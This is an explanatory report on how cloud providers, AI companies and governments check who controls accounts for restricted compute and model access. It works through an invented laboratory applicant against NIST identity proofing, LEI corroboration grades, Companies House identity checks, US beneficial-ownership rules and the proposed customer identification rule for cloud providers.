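# Independent corroboration of who controls an account in compute and model-access registries

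## What a second record is meant to prove about an account

Cloud providers, AI companies and governments keep records of who may use powerful chips and AI models. Much of this access is open to anyone with a bank card, but export law limits who may receive the most advanced chips, and AI companies withhold certain models and functions, for instance in computer security, from customers they do not know. Applicants for restricted access must state who they are, and the record keeper must decide whether that statement is enough.

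A registry here is any maintained record of who may use computing power ("compute") or a model, such as a provider's own customer file, a government's licence file or a public register. No known public registry lists the users of compute or of AI models in one place. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models already in use, cites a proposal under which compute providers would act as record-keepers and verifiers for regulators, which would leave the files with the companies.

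Most entries begin as a filing, the identity information an applicant submits about itself. A second record is evidence about the same applicant from another source. If the two agree on a fact, and the applicant had no part in creating the second record, that record corroborates the filing on that fact. Corroboration applies to one fact at a time, which is easy to forget when an applicant sends several documents at once.

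### One application, five claims

Harrow Lane Assays Ltd, an invented laboratory firm with four staff, asks an AI company for a model that ordinary customers cannot use. It sends its company registration number, a scan of the passport of its director, Joan Petrie, and an email address at its own domain. The filing contains five claims, and they need different evidence.

| Claim | What in the filing bears on it | What stays open |
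|---|---|---|
| The company exists | The registration number, once the provider looks it up | Whether the company does any business |
| The director exists | The passport, once the provider confirms that a state issued it | Whether Petrie has ever heard of Harrow Lane |
| The person applying is the director | The passport photograph, but only beside a live face | With a scan alone, nearly everything |
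| The director may act for the company | The registration number, if the register names directors; weakly, the email address | Whether the company has limited or withdrawn her authority |
| The same people will control the account next month | Nothing; the email address shows at most who holds a mailbox today | All of it |

A thief could assemble all three items without meeting anyone at Harrow Lane. Registration numbers are often public, scans of passports circulate after data breaches, and a domain that resembles the company's name costs a few dollars. The company and its director would both be real, and she would be authorized to act for the company. The only false claim would be that she is the one applying, and none of the items, as sent, would expose it.

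Now suppose the application is honest and Petrie sent it herself. A month later she sells the firm, or gives the password to a contractor and stops paying attention. Every document in the file is still genuine, but the claim that she would still control the account is now false. A better passport scan would not have helped, because it can't show who will control the account in the future. The provider can only learn that by checking again later.

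### What makes a second record independent

To corroborate that Harrow Lane exists, the provider could ask the tax authority whether the company's tax number belongs to a business of that name. The authority keeps that record for its own purposes, and Harrow Lane cannot edit it. The provider could also check Harrow Lane's website, which shows a photograph of Petrie and gives the same name and address as the filing. But this match does not corroborate the filing, because the same person wrote both.

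A record is independent if the applicant could not have written or altered it and it does not just copy the filing. A rough way to weigh a record is to compare how likely it is to match a true filing with how likely it is to match a false one. A fraudster can write a company website to fit a false filing, so the two probabilities are about equal and a match should not make the filing more credible. A tax authority's entry is much less likely to match if the company is invented, so a match is some evidence that the filing is true. It does less to rule out a thief who has used a real company's number.

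Finding out who wrote a record is easier than finding out whether its contents were copied. For example, a tax authority issues the tax number itself, but it may have taken the business address from a form that the company filled in. The entry would then be an independent source for the number but not for the address.

Companies that issue website certificates, the files a browser uses to check whose site it has reached, have had to turn this idea into rules. The *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026) from the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets those rules, cover certificates that confirm which organisation controls a website. The clause *Qualified Independent Information Source* lets an issuer rely on a database only if other industries depend on it for accurate information and its provider updates it at least once a year. The issuer may not use any entry it knows to be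 self-reported and unchecked. In *Root Causes 290 What Are QGIS and QIIS*, a discussion from the certificate seller Sectigo, a speaker recalls a source that did not qualify, in which he could have faked an identity for $149.

Banks work to a similar test. Know-your-customer (KYC) duties require them to identify customers and check what customers say about themselves, and proposals for AI and cloud services borrow the term. CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, a Caribbean body's text of the international standard against money laundering, calls for "reliable, independent source documents, data or information". It requires this check when a bank starts a relationship, handles certain one-off transactions (the general threshold is 15,000 dollars or euros), suspects a crime, or doubts the data it already holds. A filing that was sufficient at the start can therefore become insufficient later, even if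 the rules stay the same.

A passport doesn't fit the definition neatly, because the applicant supplies it. It is independent in that a state issued it, but this helps the provider only if the provider can tell whether the passport is genuine and belongs to the applicant.

### How identity proofing works

Identity proofing means establishing that an applicant is the real person they claim to be. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out how to do this in SP 800-63-4. This fourth revision, released in July 2025, added controls against forged media such as deepfakes (NIST, 2025). NIST writes the guidelines for federal agencies and other organisations may use them voluntarily, so the standard does not by itself bind an AI company.

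Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, the volume on identity proofing, set out three steps.

1. Resolution. The provider collects documents and a minimum of personal details, including a government number and normally a name, a date of birth and an address, until they pick out one individual among the people it serves.
2. Validation. The provider checks that the documents are genuine and that the details are accurate.
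3. Verification. The provider confirms that the person presenting the documents is the person to whom the issuer gave them.

The independence of identity proofing depends mainly on validation. NIST's *Identity Proofing Overview* lists two kinds of source that a provider may use. An authoritative source is the issuer of the document or detail, such as a state's motor vehicle department, or a body with direct access to the issuer's data. A credible source is subject to regulatory oversight and holds details that it can trace to an authoritative source or has compared across several sources. Details that applicants type in must pass the same check as those on their documents.

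Verification is the step that would stop the thief with Petrie's scan. The provider can compare a live face with the passport photograph, by eye or by software. It can also send a code to an address it has already validated, or make a tiny payment into a bank account and ask for the amount. NIST forbids verifying applicants by quizzing them on personal facts. Temoshok and colleagues warn that relatives and close associates can intercept codes sent by post.

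How much evidence the provider needs depends on which of three identity assurance levels (IALs) applies. NIST grades evidence as FAIR, STRONG or SUPERIOR, according to how carefully the issuer checked the person and how well a provider can verify the evidence. For example, a phone account is FAIR and a physical driving licence is STRONG. A modern passport can be SUPERIOR because its chip holds data digitally signed by the issuing state.

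- IAL1 takes one document of any grade, though FAIR evidence must either carry a portrait or similar biometric or be open to digital validation.
- IAL2 takes one SUPERIOR document, or two STRONG ones, or one STRONG and one FAIR.
- IAL3 takes the same documents as IAL2. The applicant must also appear at a site or kiosk under the provider's control, before a trained agent who attends in person or by video, and the provider keeps a biometric sample such as a facial image.

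A passport counts as STRONG evidence at most if the provider cannot check its digital signature, and Petrie sent a scan, which lacks the chip that holds the signature. Her filing might therefore include enough documents for IAL1, but it is one short for IAL2. NIST's examples of FAIR evidence include corporate ID cards, and Harrow Lane could print one for its own director. The card would qualify only if it had a formal issuing procedure, security features and details that an outside source can confirm. When a four-person company vouches for its own director, a provider would do better to ask for a different kind of evidence.

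For people who lack the usual papers, NIST's guidelines allow trusted referees and applicant references. A trusted referee is an agent specially trained to weigh unusual evidence. An applicant reference is a person who vouches for the applicant after passing identity proofing at the same level or higher. The reference is on the applicant's side, so is not strictly independent. NIST accepts some added risk from these exceptions and suggests offsetting it with narrower access or closer monitoring.

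The larger limit is scope. Temoshok and colleagues use "person" only for natural persons and leave decisions about who is entitled to a service outside the guidelines. If Petrie passes at IAL3, the provider has very good evidence that she exists and is the applicant, but it has learned nothing about Harrow Lane or her authority to bind the company. Corroboration of companies has its own grades, which rest on business registers.

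### Signing in proves something else

Authentication is the check at each sign-in. NIST describes it as establishing that whoever seeks access controls the account's secrets, which gives reasonable assurance that today's visitor is the same as the last one. The weakest of NIST's three levels requires one factor, such as a password, and the strongest requires two, including a cryptographic key that nobody can copy off its device, such as a hardware security key.

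Identity proofing shows a provider who opened an account, but the provider also needs strong authentication to know that the same person is still using it. Strong authentication without proofing shows only that the same unidentified person has returned. The provider links the two by attaching a password, phone or key to the newly proofed account, which NIST calls binding. If binding happens in a later session, the person has to return a code or match the biometric from the proofing session. At IAL3, the provider hands over or enrols the first key in the proofing agent's presence.

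Neither check does much about an account holder who shares access on purpose. Petrie, for example, could mail someone a physical key even if nobody can copy it. NIST states that its authentication levels protect against theft of credentials and are not intended to stop a subscriber from disclosing them willingly. It adds that very few technical controls can detect such sharing.

An applicant might also lose the account before she ever uses it. Temoshok and colleagues list social engineering among the threats to identity proofing. An attacker deceives or coerces a real person into completing the process, then controls the resulting account. In their example, the attacker poses as a potential employer and collects a job-seeker's documents. If the victim completes the checks herself, both the passport and the face are real. The suggested defences are training agents to notice distress or coercion,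 sending a notice to a validated address, and meeting applicants in person. These are sensible, but they depend on somebody noticing that something is wrong.

Authority also needs separate evidence. Biometric Update's *Crypto pushes identity beyond KYC and into the transaction* quotes Jeremy Blackburn as saying that "logging in is not authority to move company assets". His company, ChainIT, sells digital wallets with identity checks, but he is right about the distinction. Petrie's password still works the day after Harrow Lane dismisses her, unless someone tells the provider.

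### Holder, owner and controller

Three roles are easy to confuse in a case like this. The account holder is the person or organisation that the registry names as responsible for the account, here Harrow Lane Assays Ltd. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, whatever names appear on its papers. Suppose this is Petrie's cousin, who holds most of the shares through a nominee, someone listed as the shareholder on the cousin's behalf. Account control is the power to decide what the account does, regardless of who the account holder is. Here the contractor has that power, because he or she has the password and writes the queries. In a very small firm, one person may own the company and run the account, but a provider cannot assume this.

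Banking rules do more to identify the owner than identity proofing does. Guidance for banks that Better Regulation reproduces extends customer checks to beneficial owners and to people who act on a customer's behalf. It quotes an international definition under which the beneficial owner may also be the person on whose behalf a transaction takes place. That definition comes close to describing who controls an account. However, a bank can apply it to a particular payment by asking whose money is moving, while Harrow Lane made its filing before it had sent the model any queries, so there was no transaction to ask about.

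The FSRC, the financial regulator of Saint Kitts and Nevis, describes verifying a beneficial owner's identity as proving that the natural person named "truly exists". Proving ownership requires further evidence about shares, voting rights and nominees. A draft EU rule, AMLA's *Article 10 Reasonable measures for verification of the beneficial owner* (2026), lists a search of public registers other than the central ones among the acceptable measures. This is a sensible precaution if the company itself supplied the central entry.

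The hardest case for all these records is a reseller, a business that buys access in its own name and passes it to others. Even if the reseller is a real company with an honest director and a correctly declared owner, strangers can still decide what its account does. Evidence of that has to come from how the account is used. Temoshok and colleagues point to payment-fraud data as one possible sign of a compromised account, and they require a provider that permits several accounts per person to keep a map of those that share a government number or other core details. Ansari observes that nobody has yet worked out how to run KYC for everyday use of AI models, which would involve a mass of small requests, many of them generated by programs, rather than the large, identifiable customers and long jobs typical of training runs.

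## Company registers and the Legal Entity Identifier

Some AI companies ask business customers for a registration number, and a provider can look up Harrow Lane's in seconds. If the number, name and address all match the public register, the company probably exists. How much more the provider learns depends on the source of the register's entries, which is often the company itself.

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) system publishes a grade for this. An LEI is a code that identifies a single company, fund or other legal entity worldwide, and financial regulators in many countries require firms to have one. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the system and accredits the organisations that issue the codes, including Bloomberg and the London Stock Exchange. GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) counts about 3.1 million active codes at the end of June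 2026.

### How an issuer checks an entry

GLEIF's *State Transition and Validation Rules for Common Data File formats* (2025) set out what an issuer must do before it publishes a code.

1. The company supplies its own details, including its legal name, legal form, registered address and headquarters address.
2. The issuer looks for the company in a public source, normally one on GLEIF's list of registration authorities. The list includes business registries and financial supervisors, and gives each a code.
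3. The issuer compares the two sets of details, then publishes the record with the source's code, the company's number in that source and a grade.

Anyone who reads the record can therefore see which register the issuer relied on, which is more than most commercial databases offer. However, GLEIF defines verification as a state in which "Entered data matches exactly the Validation source". An issuer can meet that definition by finding Harrow Lane's address in the national register, without having to find out how the register got the address.

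### One company in three grades

Suppose Harrow Lane applies for an LEI in a country whose register publishes each company's name, number, legal form and full address. The issuer finds that all of these match the application, so the record is *fully corroborated*. A missing postal code would not lower the grade, because the issuer can work it out from the rest of the address.

If a register in another country published only the town, the issuer would have to get the street from Harrow Lane. The record would then be *partially corroborated*, because the company's name and number would have an outside source but the street would not. Manolova (2026) explains in *Transforming Data into Opportunities* that such gaps usually arise because the local authority does not collect or disclose the missing detail.

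Now suppose that Petrie and her colleagues run the laboratory through a trust, in a country where trusts do not have to register. The issuer has no public source and must work from documents that the trust provides. It must use its full efforts and local expertise to confirm that the applicant exists, but it must still grade the record *entity-supplied only*. An issuer also has to give this grade while it waits for GLEIF to decide whether to add a new register to the list. A low grade is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty, because it mostly reflects what the applicant's country records and publishes.

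Manolova reports that 87.64% of records were fully corroborated at the end of February 2026, 3.86% were partially corroborated and 8.5% were entity-supplied only. The fully corroborated share rose to 87.9% by the end of June.

Even a fully corroborated LEI record, the top grade, has no field for directors, so Harrow Lane's would not name Petrie. The headquarters address may also not be where the company is controlled, which is what a provider wants to know. GLEIF defines it as the place where the entity's main centre of control resides, but if the register holds only one address for an ordinary company, the issuer must enter it as both the legal and the headquarters address. If Harrow Lane had registered at its accountant's office, a fully corroborated record would give that office as the centre of control.

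### Renewal, lapse and parent companies

An LEI record needs renewal every year. The issuer reminds the company at least six weeks ahead, the company reports any changes, and the issuer revalidates the whole record. If the company does nothing, the issuer checks that it is still operating and marks the record as lapsed. The record stays public, and the company can revive it at any time.

Many companies do not renew their codes. GLEIF reports a renewal rate of 57.1% for the second quarter of 2026, with 62% of codes in good standing at the end of the quarter. The renewal rate was 89.8% in Japan, while in China 97.8% of codes had gone unrenewed. Since 87.9% of records have the top grade, at least roughly a quarter of all records are fully corroborated but no longer in good standing. A provider that checks only the grade could be relying on a comparison that an issuer made years ago.

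Since 2017, the system has also collected data on parent companies under the label "who owns whom", which is misleading because the test comes from accounting. A direct parent is the nearest entity that includes the company in its consolidated financial statements, and an ultimate parent is the highest such entity. An issuer must prove the link with primary documents such as consolidated accounts, regulatory filings or contracts. GLEIF does not accept commercial databases compiled from other sources, which helps guard against copied data.

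That safeguard applies only when a company names a parent. A company can instead report an exception, for example that natural persons control it or that the law prevents disclosure. Issuers are not responsible for validating these reasons. They are also not responsible for validating a claim that no parent exists, but they must respond if somebody challenges that claim.

In June 2026, 89% of entities reported that they had no direct parent under the accounting definition. Another 3% treated the information as non-public, 4% had a parent without an LEI, and 4% named a parent that had one. Issuers had fully corroborated 51.2% of the relationships in the last group and relied on documents from the company for 42.6%. Public evidence therefore fully confirms a named direct parent for about 2% of entities in the system.

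Most of the 89% are probably telling the truth, since people rather than companies own most small firms. Harrow Lane could truthfully report that natural persons control it, and the record would not name the cousin who holds most of the shares through a nominee. A subsidiary hiding its parent could make the same report, and its LEI issuer would have no duty to check the claim.

### Companies House before and after the reform

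Most British companies are not in the LEI system. About 224,000 UK entities have reported parent data to it, while the Companies House register lists 5.5 million companies, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026). A provider checking a small British applicant will usually go straight to the Companies House register.

For most of its history, Companies House recorded what companies sent as long as the forms were complete, and it had little power to question the contents. Directors and owners did not have to prove who they were. In 2013 a businessman, Kevin Brewer, registered a company that listed the business secretary, Vince Cable, as a director without Cable's knowledge. Brewer said he wanted to show how easy it was, and a court fined him in 2018. Until someone corrected the entry, anyone who checked Cable's name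 against the register would have found a match.

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave the registrar stronger powers, and mandatory identity checks began on 18 November 2025. The checks cover directors, members of limited liability partnerships, and people with significant control (PSCs). A PSC is someone who meets one of the register's tests for owning or controlling a company, such as holding more than a quarter of its shares. A new director must pass the check before taking office, and a new PSC has 14 days to pass it. Existing directors had to comply by the date of their company's next annual confirmation statement, which spread their checks over twelve months.

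The person verifies their identity with photo identification, either through the government's free online service or through an authorised firm such as an accountant. Companies House then issues a personal code, which the person must supply, with a statement, for every role they hold. Identity proofing alone would show only that a Vince Cable exists, but the code and statement also show that the verified person has accepted this role at this company, unless someone has stolen or borrowed the code. These checks would make Brewer's trick much harder today.

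The check doesn't cover people whom the company leaves out. If Harrow Lane never declares the cousin as a PSC, Companies House won't know to verify him or her. Petrie could pass every check and still be a willing front. The reform is good at catching false names on the register but poor at finding hidden controllers, because their names aren't on it.

Compliance was slow until the deadline approached. According to official figures cited in *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026), only 55% of directors and 42% of people with significant control had confirmed a verified identity by the end of June 2026. Spotlight on Corruption learned through a freedom of information request that Companies House sent 983,000 letters about non-compliance between November 2025 and May 2026.

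Compliance had improved considerably by 11 November. ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026) gives the figures behind the official headline: 88.1% of companies had met the requirements tied to their confirmation statement, and 11.4% were on a route towards compliance or enforcement. Companies House had verified 12.18 million appointments, or 82.94% of those on the register. About 2.5 million were still unverified, though some were not yet due. An appointment is a role, so a person with five directorships counts five times.

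The checks also turned up errors. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports more than 75,000 corrections to personal data and 14,000 inaccurate addresses for PSCs. It does not separate lies from typing mistakes and old addresses, so these numbers can't measure past fraud, but they do show that the register contained many wrong entries. Better detection has also stopped more than 4,200 suspicious filings, including over 2,700 attempts to form companies.

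Several gaps remained as 2026 ended. Companies House had postponed identity checks on the people who submit documents, and compulsory registration for outside filing agents, until at least November 2026, according to Knights' *Companies House extends the deadline for compulsory ID checks*. It also left companies that act as directors, and the officers of companies that count as PSCs, for a later stage, according to Caithness Business' *Companies House confirms identity verification rollout from 18 November 2025*. Using a company as a director is an obvious way to put a layer between the register and a human being.

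Enforcement has been light so far. In September 2026, the Insolvency Service won its first convictions for acting as a director without identity verification. Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions* (2026) describes one director, Jill White, who took part in board decisions and signed accounts while unverified. She completed the check about nine months late, shortly before her court appearance, and the court fined her £166 plus costs. A fine that small may be enough to make a forgetful director comply, but it would hardly deter someone who wants restricted access to an AI model.

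A provider can't assume that every name on the register has passed a check. Companies House plans to add public notes to entries whose deadline has passed, but its November announcement gave no start date. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Market Business News, 2026) recommends using the register alongside the usual checks on ownership, authority and trading history, even for verified entries.

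### Ownership records in the United States

The United States has moved in the opposite direction. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, companies were to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. An interim rule of 26 March 2025 removed most of that duty. On 11 August 2026, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced a final rule that makes the change permanent for US companies and US persons. The rule took effect three days later.

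According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), only certain entities formed under foreign law and registered to do business in a US state or tribal jurisdiction must still report, and they do not have to name owners who are US persons. FinCEN will also delete what US persons had already filed. Aschettino, in *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting*, describes this as a one-time deletion that FinCEN will coordinate with the National Archives.

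The loss to AI companies is limited, because they could not have searched the FinCEN database themselves. Congress reserved access for government agencies and, with the customer's consent, financial institutions. The reporting companies also supplied the information themselves, so it had the same weakness as an unchecked register. But a false report to a federal agency carries penalties, and an investigator or a bank could have compared a report with what the company said elsewhere, which is no longer possible for domestic companies.

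If Harrow Lane were American, a provider could confirm that it exists by checking with the state that formed it. But state registries generally do not record beneficial owners, so the provider would have to ask Harrow Lane who owns it and judge the answer from documents Harrow Lane supplies, such as a shareholder list. There are partial exceptions because, as Troutman Pepper Locke point out, the federal exemption does not override state law, and New York's LLC Transparency Act has imposed its own disclosure duties since 1 January 2026.

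New York will also collect ownership information from a small group of AI companies under the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) dates the Act's amendments to 27 March 2026 and their effect to 1 January 2027. A large frontier developer, one with annual gross revenue above $500 million, may not operate in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act enters into force*.

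Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* lists what that statement must contain. The developer must give every name under which it does business, its principal address and its offices in New York. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, it must also list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more, or did so in the previous five years. This goes much further than the British test, which would not cover a shareholder with 20% and no other form of control. The five-year period should also make it harder to hide an owner by moving shares just before filing.

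The developer writes the list, however, and the law does not require anyone to check it. The amended Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules, which it could use to demand share registers or other evidence. Unless the department does so, an entry in this register is a self-declaration with legal consequences. Even a well-checked list would name only the owners of AI developers, so a developer could not use it to find out who controls a customer such as Harrow Lane.

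### One address, three matching records

Suppose Harrow Lane gave Companies House a false address when it was formed, and nobody questioned it. An LEI issuer later compares the company's application with the register, finds the same address and grades the record fully corroborated. A commercial database then copies the entry. When Harrow Lane applies to an AI company using the same address, the AI company finds three outside records that match, but all three are based on the form Harrow Lane filed with Companies House.

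Suppose, for illustration, that a true address always matches an outside record and a false one matches an independent record one time in ten. Three independent matches would then be 1,000 times as likely with a true address as with a false one (10 × 10 × 10). But Harrow Lane wrote the register entry and the other two records are copies of it, so all three would match even if the address were false. The provider therefore learns nothing from the matches about whether the address is true. If Companies House had checked the address well enough to catch nine in ten false ones, the three matches together would be 10 times as likely with a true address as with a false one, because the two copies would still add nothing.

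A provider can apply the website-certificate rule against unchecked entries to each field of a company's record separately. The fields appear on one page and look equally official, but they may not all have been checked. Companies House creates the registration number and the date of incorporation itself. Somebody may now have checked a director's name against a passport, while the registered address may still be whatever the company wrote.

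An LEI record helps with the tracing because it includes a code that identifies the register the issuer used. The provider then needs to know what that register checks, which varies by country, by data field and, in Britain since 2025, by whether a director has verified their identity. If the register only repeats the company's statement, the provider has to look for a source that does not rely on that statement.

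Companies House publishes its entries to everyone, so making them more accurate also lets a thief copy them into a more convincing false application.

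## The US proposal to identify foreign cloud customers

A company can use powerful chips without buying them by renting processing, storage and networks from a cloud provider and running its choice of software on them, an arrangement known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed that American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. Providers had told the department that the data they collected before opening an account varied, though most asked for an email address and a means of payment.

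The proposal began as a measure against hacking. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to write a rule requiring cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. The order, *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, says that foreign attackers rent American servers, then move to new ones and destroy the evidence before officials can obtain information through the courts. Foreign resellers make this easier because they may not record who their customers are.

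President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added AI to the effort by directing the department to require reports when foreign customers train large AI models. It also directed the department to make foreign resellers check identities too. In the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), Biden presented the order as a further step under the same national emergency over cyberattacks.

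### A threshold based on computing power

Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a narrower scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. A provider would check a customer's identity only if the customer's project needed more than a set number of computing operations. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate this number without looking at anyone's code. For example, 1,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second would perform about 10²⁴ in 30 days.

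Egan and Heim suggested setting the initial threshold at the amount of computing used to train models such as GPT-4, which had cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models had reached that level in 2023. They expected more developers to cross the threshold as training runs grew, and wanted the government to review it regularly. Better algorithms might justify lowering it, since they achieve the same result with less computing.

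For customers above the threshold, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, a tax number, lists of directors and board members, and each beneficial owner's date of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number. It would compare these with government registries, ask what the computing was for, and watch for use that did not match the stated purpose. Egan and Heim acknowledge that this purpose is hard to verify, partly because some providers sell services designed to stop even the provider from seeing a customer's data. They suggest looking at how the customer wants its chips connected, which the provider knows from the order.

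An AI developer could stay below a threshold by dividing a project among several accounts or providers. When US banks had to report transactions over $10,000, some customers similarly split their money into smaller amounts, which Congress later made a crime. Cloud providers could detect some divided projects by sharing information, but US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share.

Even so, the threshold has the advantage of triggering the identity check based on the provider's own usage measurements rather than information the customer supplies. The Commerce Department chose nationality as its trigger, which a provider cannot determine by measuring usage.

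### What providers would collect

Under the proposal, every US provider of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) would need a written Customer Identification Program (CIP) that sets out how it identifies customers and checks the information they give. US resellers would count as providers, but foreign subsidiaries of US providers would not. Resellers could adopt the CIP of the company they buy from.

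The definition of IaaS includes free trials and proxy services, which relay a user's internet traffic. Customers must be able to run software they choose, so the definition would cover a rented server but probably not ordinary use of a finished AI model. Harrow Lane's request for a restricted model would therefore probably fall outside the rule. Suppose instead that Harrow Lane, a British firm, wants to rent servers from an American provider and run its own software on them. The provider would need the following information.

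| Information | Who creates the record | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Name, business address, country of formation, places of use | Harrow Lane | Whether the company exists, once the provider consults a register |
| Names, addresses and contact details of beneficial owners | Harrow Lane | Who owns or controls the company |
| Means and source of payment | Harrow Lane, though a bank or card company holds a matching record | Who pays |
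| Email address and telephone number | Harrow Lane | Who answers messages |
| Internet (IP) addresses, with the date and time of each access | The provider's own systems | Where the account's users appear to connect from |

The Bureau of Industry and Security connects only the IP addresses with continuing checks on who owns or controls the account. Harrow Lane also has less opportunity to supply these itself than any other item. But an IP address identifies an internet connection rather than a person, and a user can hide behind a proxy or another rented server. If Harrow Lane's sign-ins suddenly moved to another continent, the provider would have reason to ask questions, but it would not know whether Petrie was travelling or someone else was using her password.

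The department left out national identification numbers because public feedback had persuaded it that verifying them would be unduly burdensome and was not necessary to establish identity. Without such a number, a cloud provider would have less information to distinguish between two people who share a name.

### How a provider would decide who is foreign

The rule would cover an account only if the customer or one of its beneficial owners is foreign, so the provider would have to determine that first. US persons include citizens, lawful permanent residents, companies formed under US law and anyone located in the United States. If the provider determines that the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, the rule would require nothing further.

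The draft regulation requires "reasonable due diligence to ascertain the true identity" of anyone who claims to be a US person, so the customer's word alone would not be enough. A later clause exempts an account if the provider verifies, through documents or other methods, that everyone concerned is a US person. However, the department says in its explanation of the draft that providers would not have to verify customers' identities for accounts opened by a US person, unless a foreign owner joined or someone resold the account to a foreigner.

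These passages are hard to reconcile. The most natural reading is that a provider must look into a customer's claim to be American but need not check it as thoroughly as it would check a foreigner's identity. The draft does not specify what evidence would be enough, so a provider might accept an American billing address and telephone number that the customer supplied and nobody else confirmed. The department was unsure whether the information collected would let providers distinguish foreign customers accurately, and asked the public for comment on this.

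A foreign attacker could also form an American company. The company would be a US person, but the rule would still apply if any of its beneficial owners were foreign. The provider would usually have to learn who the owners are from the company itself. If the attacker named an American friend as the sole owner, the provider could confirm from the register that the company exists, and see that the friend's passport is real, without discovering the attacker.

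Much depends on this first decision. Suppose, using invented figures, that full verification catches 95% of false identities and the lighter check on supposed Americans catches 30%. If 80 of 100 dishonest foreign applicants claim to be American, the provider catches 24 of them and 19 of the other 20, or 43 in total. Perfect full verification would raise the total only to 44. If all 100 claimed to be American, the provider would catch 30.

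Mistakes would also be hard to find later. The draft's minimum list of records applies to foreign customers, and providers would report to the department on foreign customers they had failed to verify. An attacker whom the provider had wrongly classed as American would appear in neither the required records nor the reports. The department even asked whether to make providers delete the data they had collected on accounts that only US persons could use.

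### Documents, databases and a "reasonable belief"

Once a provider has classed Harrow Lane as foreign, it must form a reasonable belief that it knows the company's true identity. This wording comes from banking. Mayer Brown (2024), a law firm, traces it to the customer identification rules that Congress introduced after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The same standard covers credit unions, brokers and mutual funds. FinCEN (2024) describes it as a belief about "each of their customers", so a bank does not have to decide whether a customer is foreign before verifying their identity.

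Under the proposal, a provider's procedures must reflect the risks of its services, the ways customers open accounts, the information available and the kind of customers it has. A provider that followed good procedures might still have complied even if an excellent forger led it to a reasonable but wrong belief about who a customer was. This is fair to the provider, but it means that compliance does not prove a customer's identity.

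The provider could reach its belief in two ways, or combine them.

- Documentary verification uses papers such as a passport or a certificate of incorporation. The CIP must state which documents the provider accepts and how it finds out whether they are valid.
- Non-documentary verification uses other evidence, for example a comparison of the customer's address with a commercial database. The CIP must describe the methods.

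Neither checking a document nor consulting a database is always more independent. The provider can confirm Harrow Lane's certificate of incorporation with Companies House, while a commercial database may only repeat what Harrow Lane wrote. Unlike the guidelines for issuers of website certificates, the draft does not prohibit relying on information copied this way.

The draft also requires a provider that relies on documents to check that they are valid, but no clause specifically requires it to compare the passport with the face of the person presenting it, which NIST treats as a separate step. A careful provider would probably make that comparison before claiming a reasonable belief about Petrie. The department asked whether to refer to NIST's guidelines, and whether to require particular methods such as email or payment verification.

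If these methods fail, or leave the provider in doubt about a company, the provider must find out more about the individuals behind the account, including its signatories. This is the closest the draft comes to requiring a check on who may act for the company. But a thief who applies with Harrow Lane's real registration number and Petrie's real passport details may not raise any doubt, so the provider might never look into those individuals.

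### Beneficial owners and the people using the account

The provider would have to verify both a company and its beneficial owners. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns or controls at least 25% of it. Petrie's cousin, who holds most of Harrow Lane through a nominee, would qualify. As the director, Petrie might also qualify, though the department asked for comments on what "substantial control" should mean.

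The contractor who has the password and writes the software would probably not qualify as a beneficial owner, because the definition concerns control of the customer and the contractor controls only the customer's account. A provider could therefore verify every beneficial owner perfectly and still miss the person who decides what the servers do.

The provider would need procedures to require customers to report new beneficial owners and to check periodically that its information was still accurate. The periodic checks matter more, because a customer who hid an owner at the start is unlikely to report one later. The draft sets no interval for these checks.

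### Resellers would do their own checks

The American provider would have to make sure that each of its foreign resellers had its own CIP. It would send the department a yearly certification for each reseller and hand over a reseller's written CIP within ten days of a request. If the provider received evidence that a reseller was not following its CIP, it would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. It would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew the reseller had not fixed the problem.

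This would be a real improvement on not asking. But the American provider would check the reseller's procedures, and the reseller would check the people who use the servers. A dishonest reseller could write an excellent CIP and ignore it. The document would look the same whether or not the reseller followed it, so the provider would have to detect the problem through complaints, unusual activity or an audit.

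### What happens when verification fails

Under the draft, providers should verify customers before opening an account, but they may decide when an unverified customer can use one while verification is pending, perhaps with restricted permissions or closer monitoring. The CIP must state when the provider will refuse or close an account. It must also offer some form of redress to customers who fail verification, which would matter to an honest applicant with unusual documents.

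Providers would have to tell the department how many foreign customers' accounts remained unverified. For each of these accounts, they would report when it was opened, how they planned to verify the customer and when they would close it if that plan failed. They would also explain how they would stop the same people from opening new accounts. They would have to keep identity records for at least two years after an account was closed or last used.

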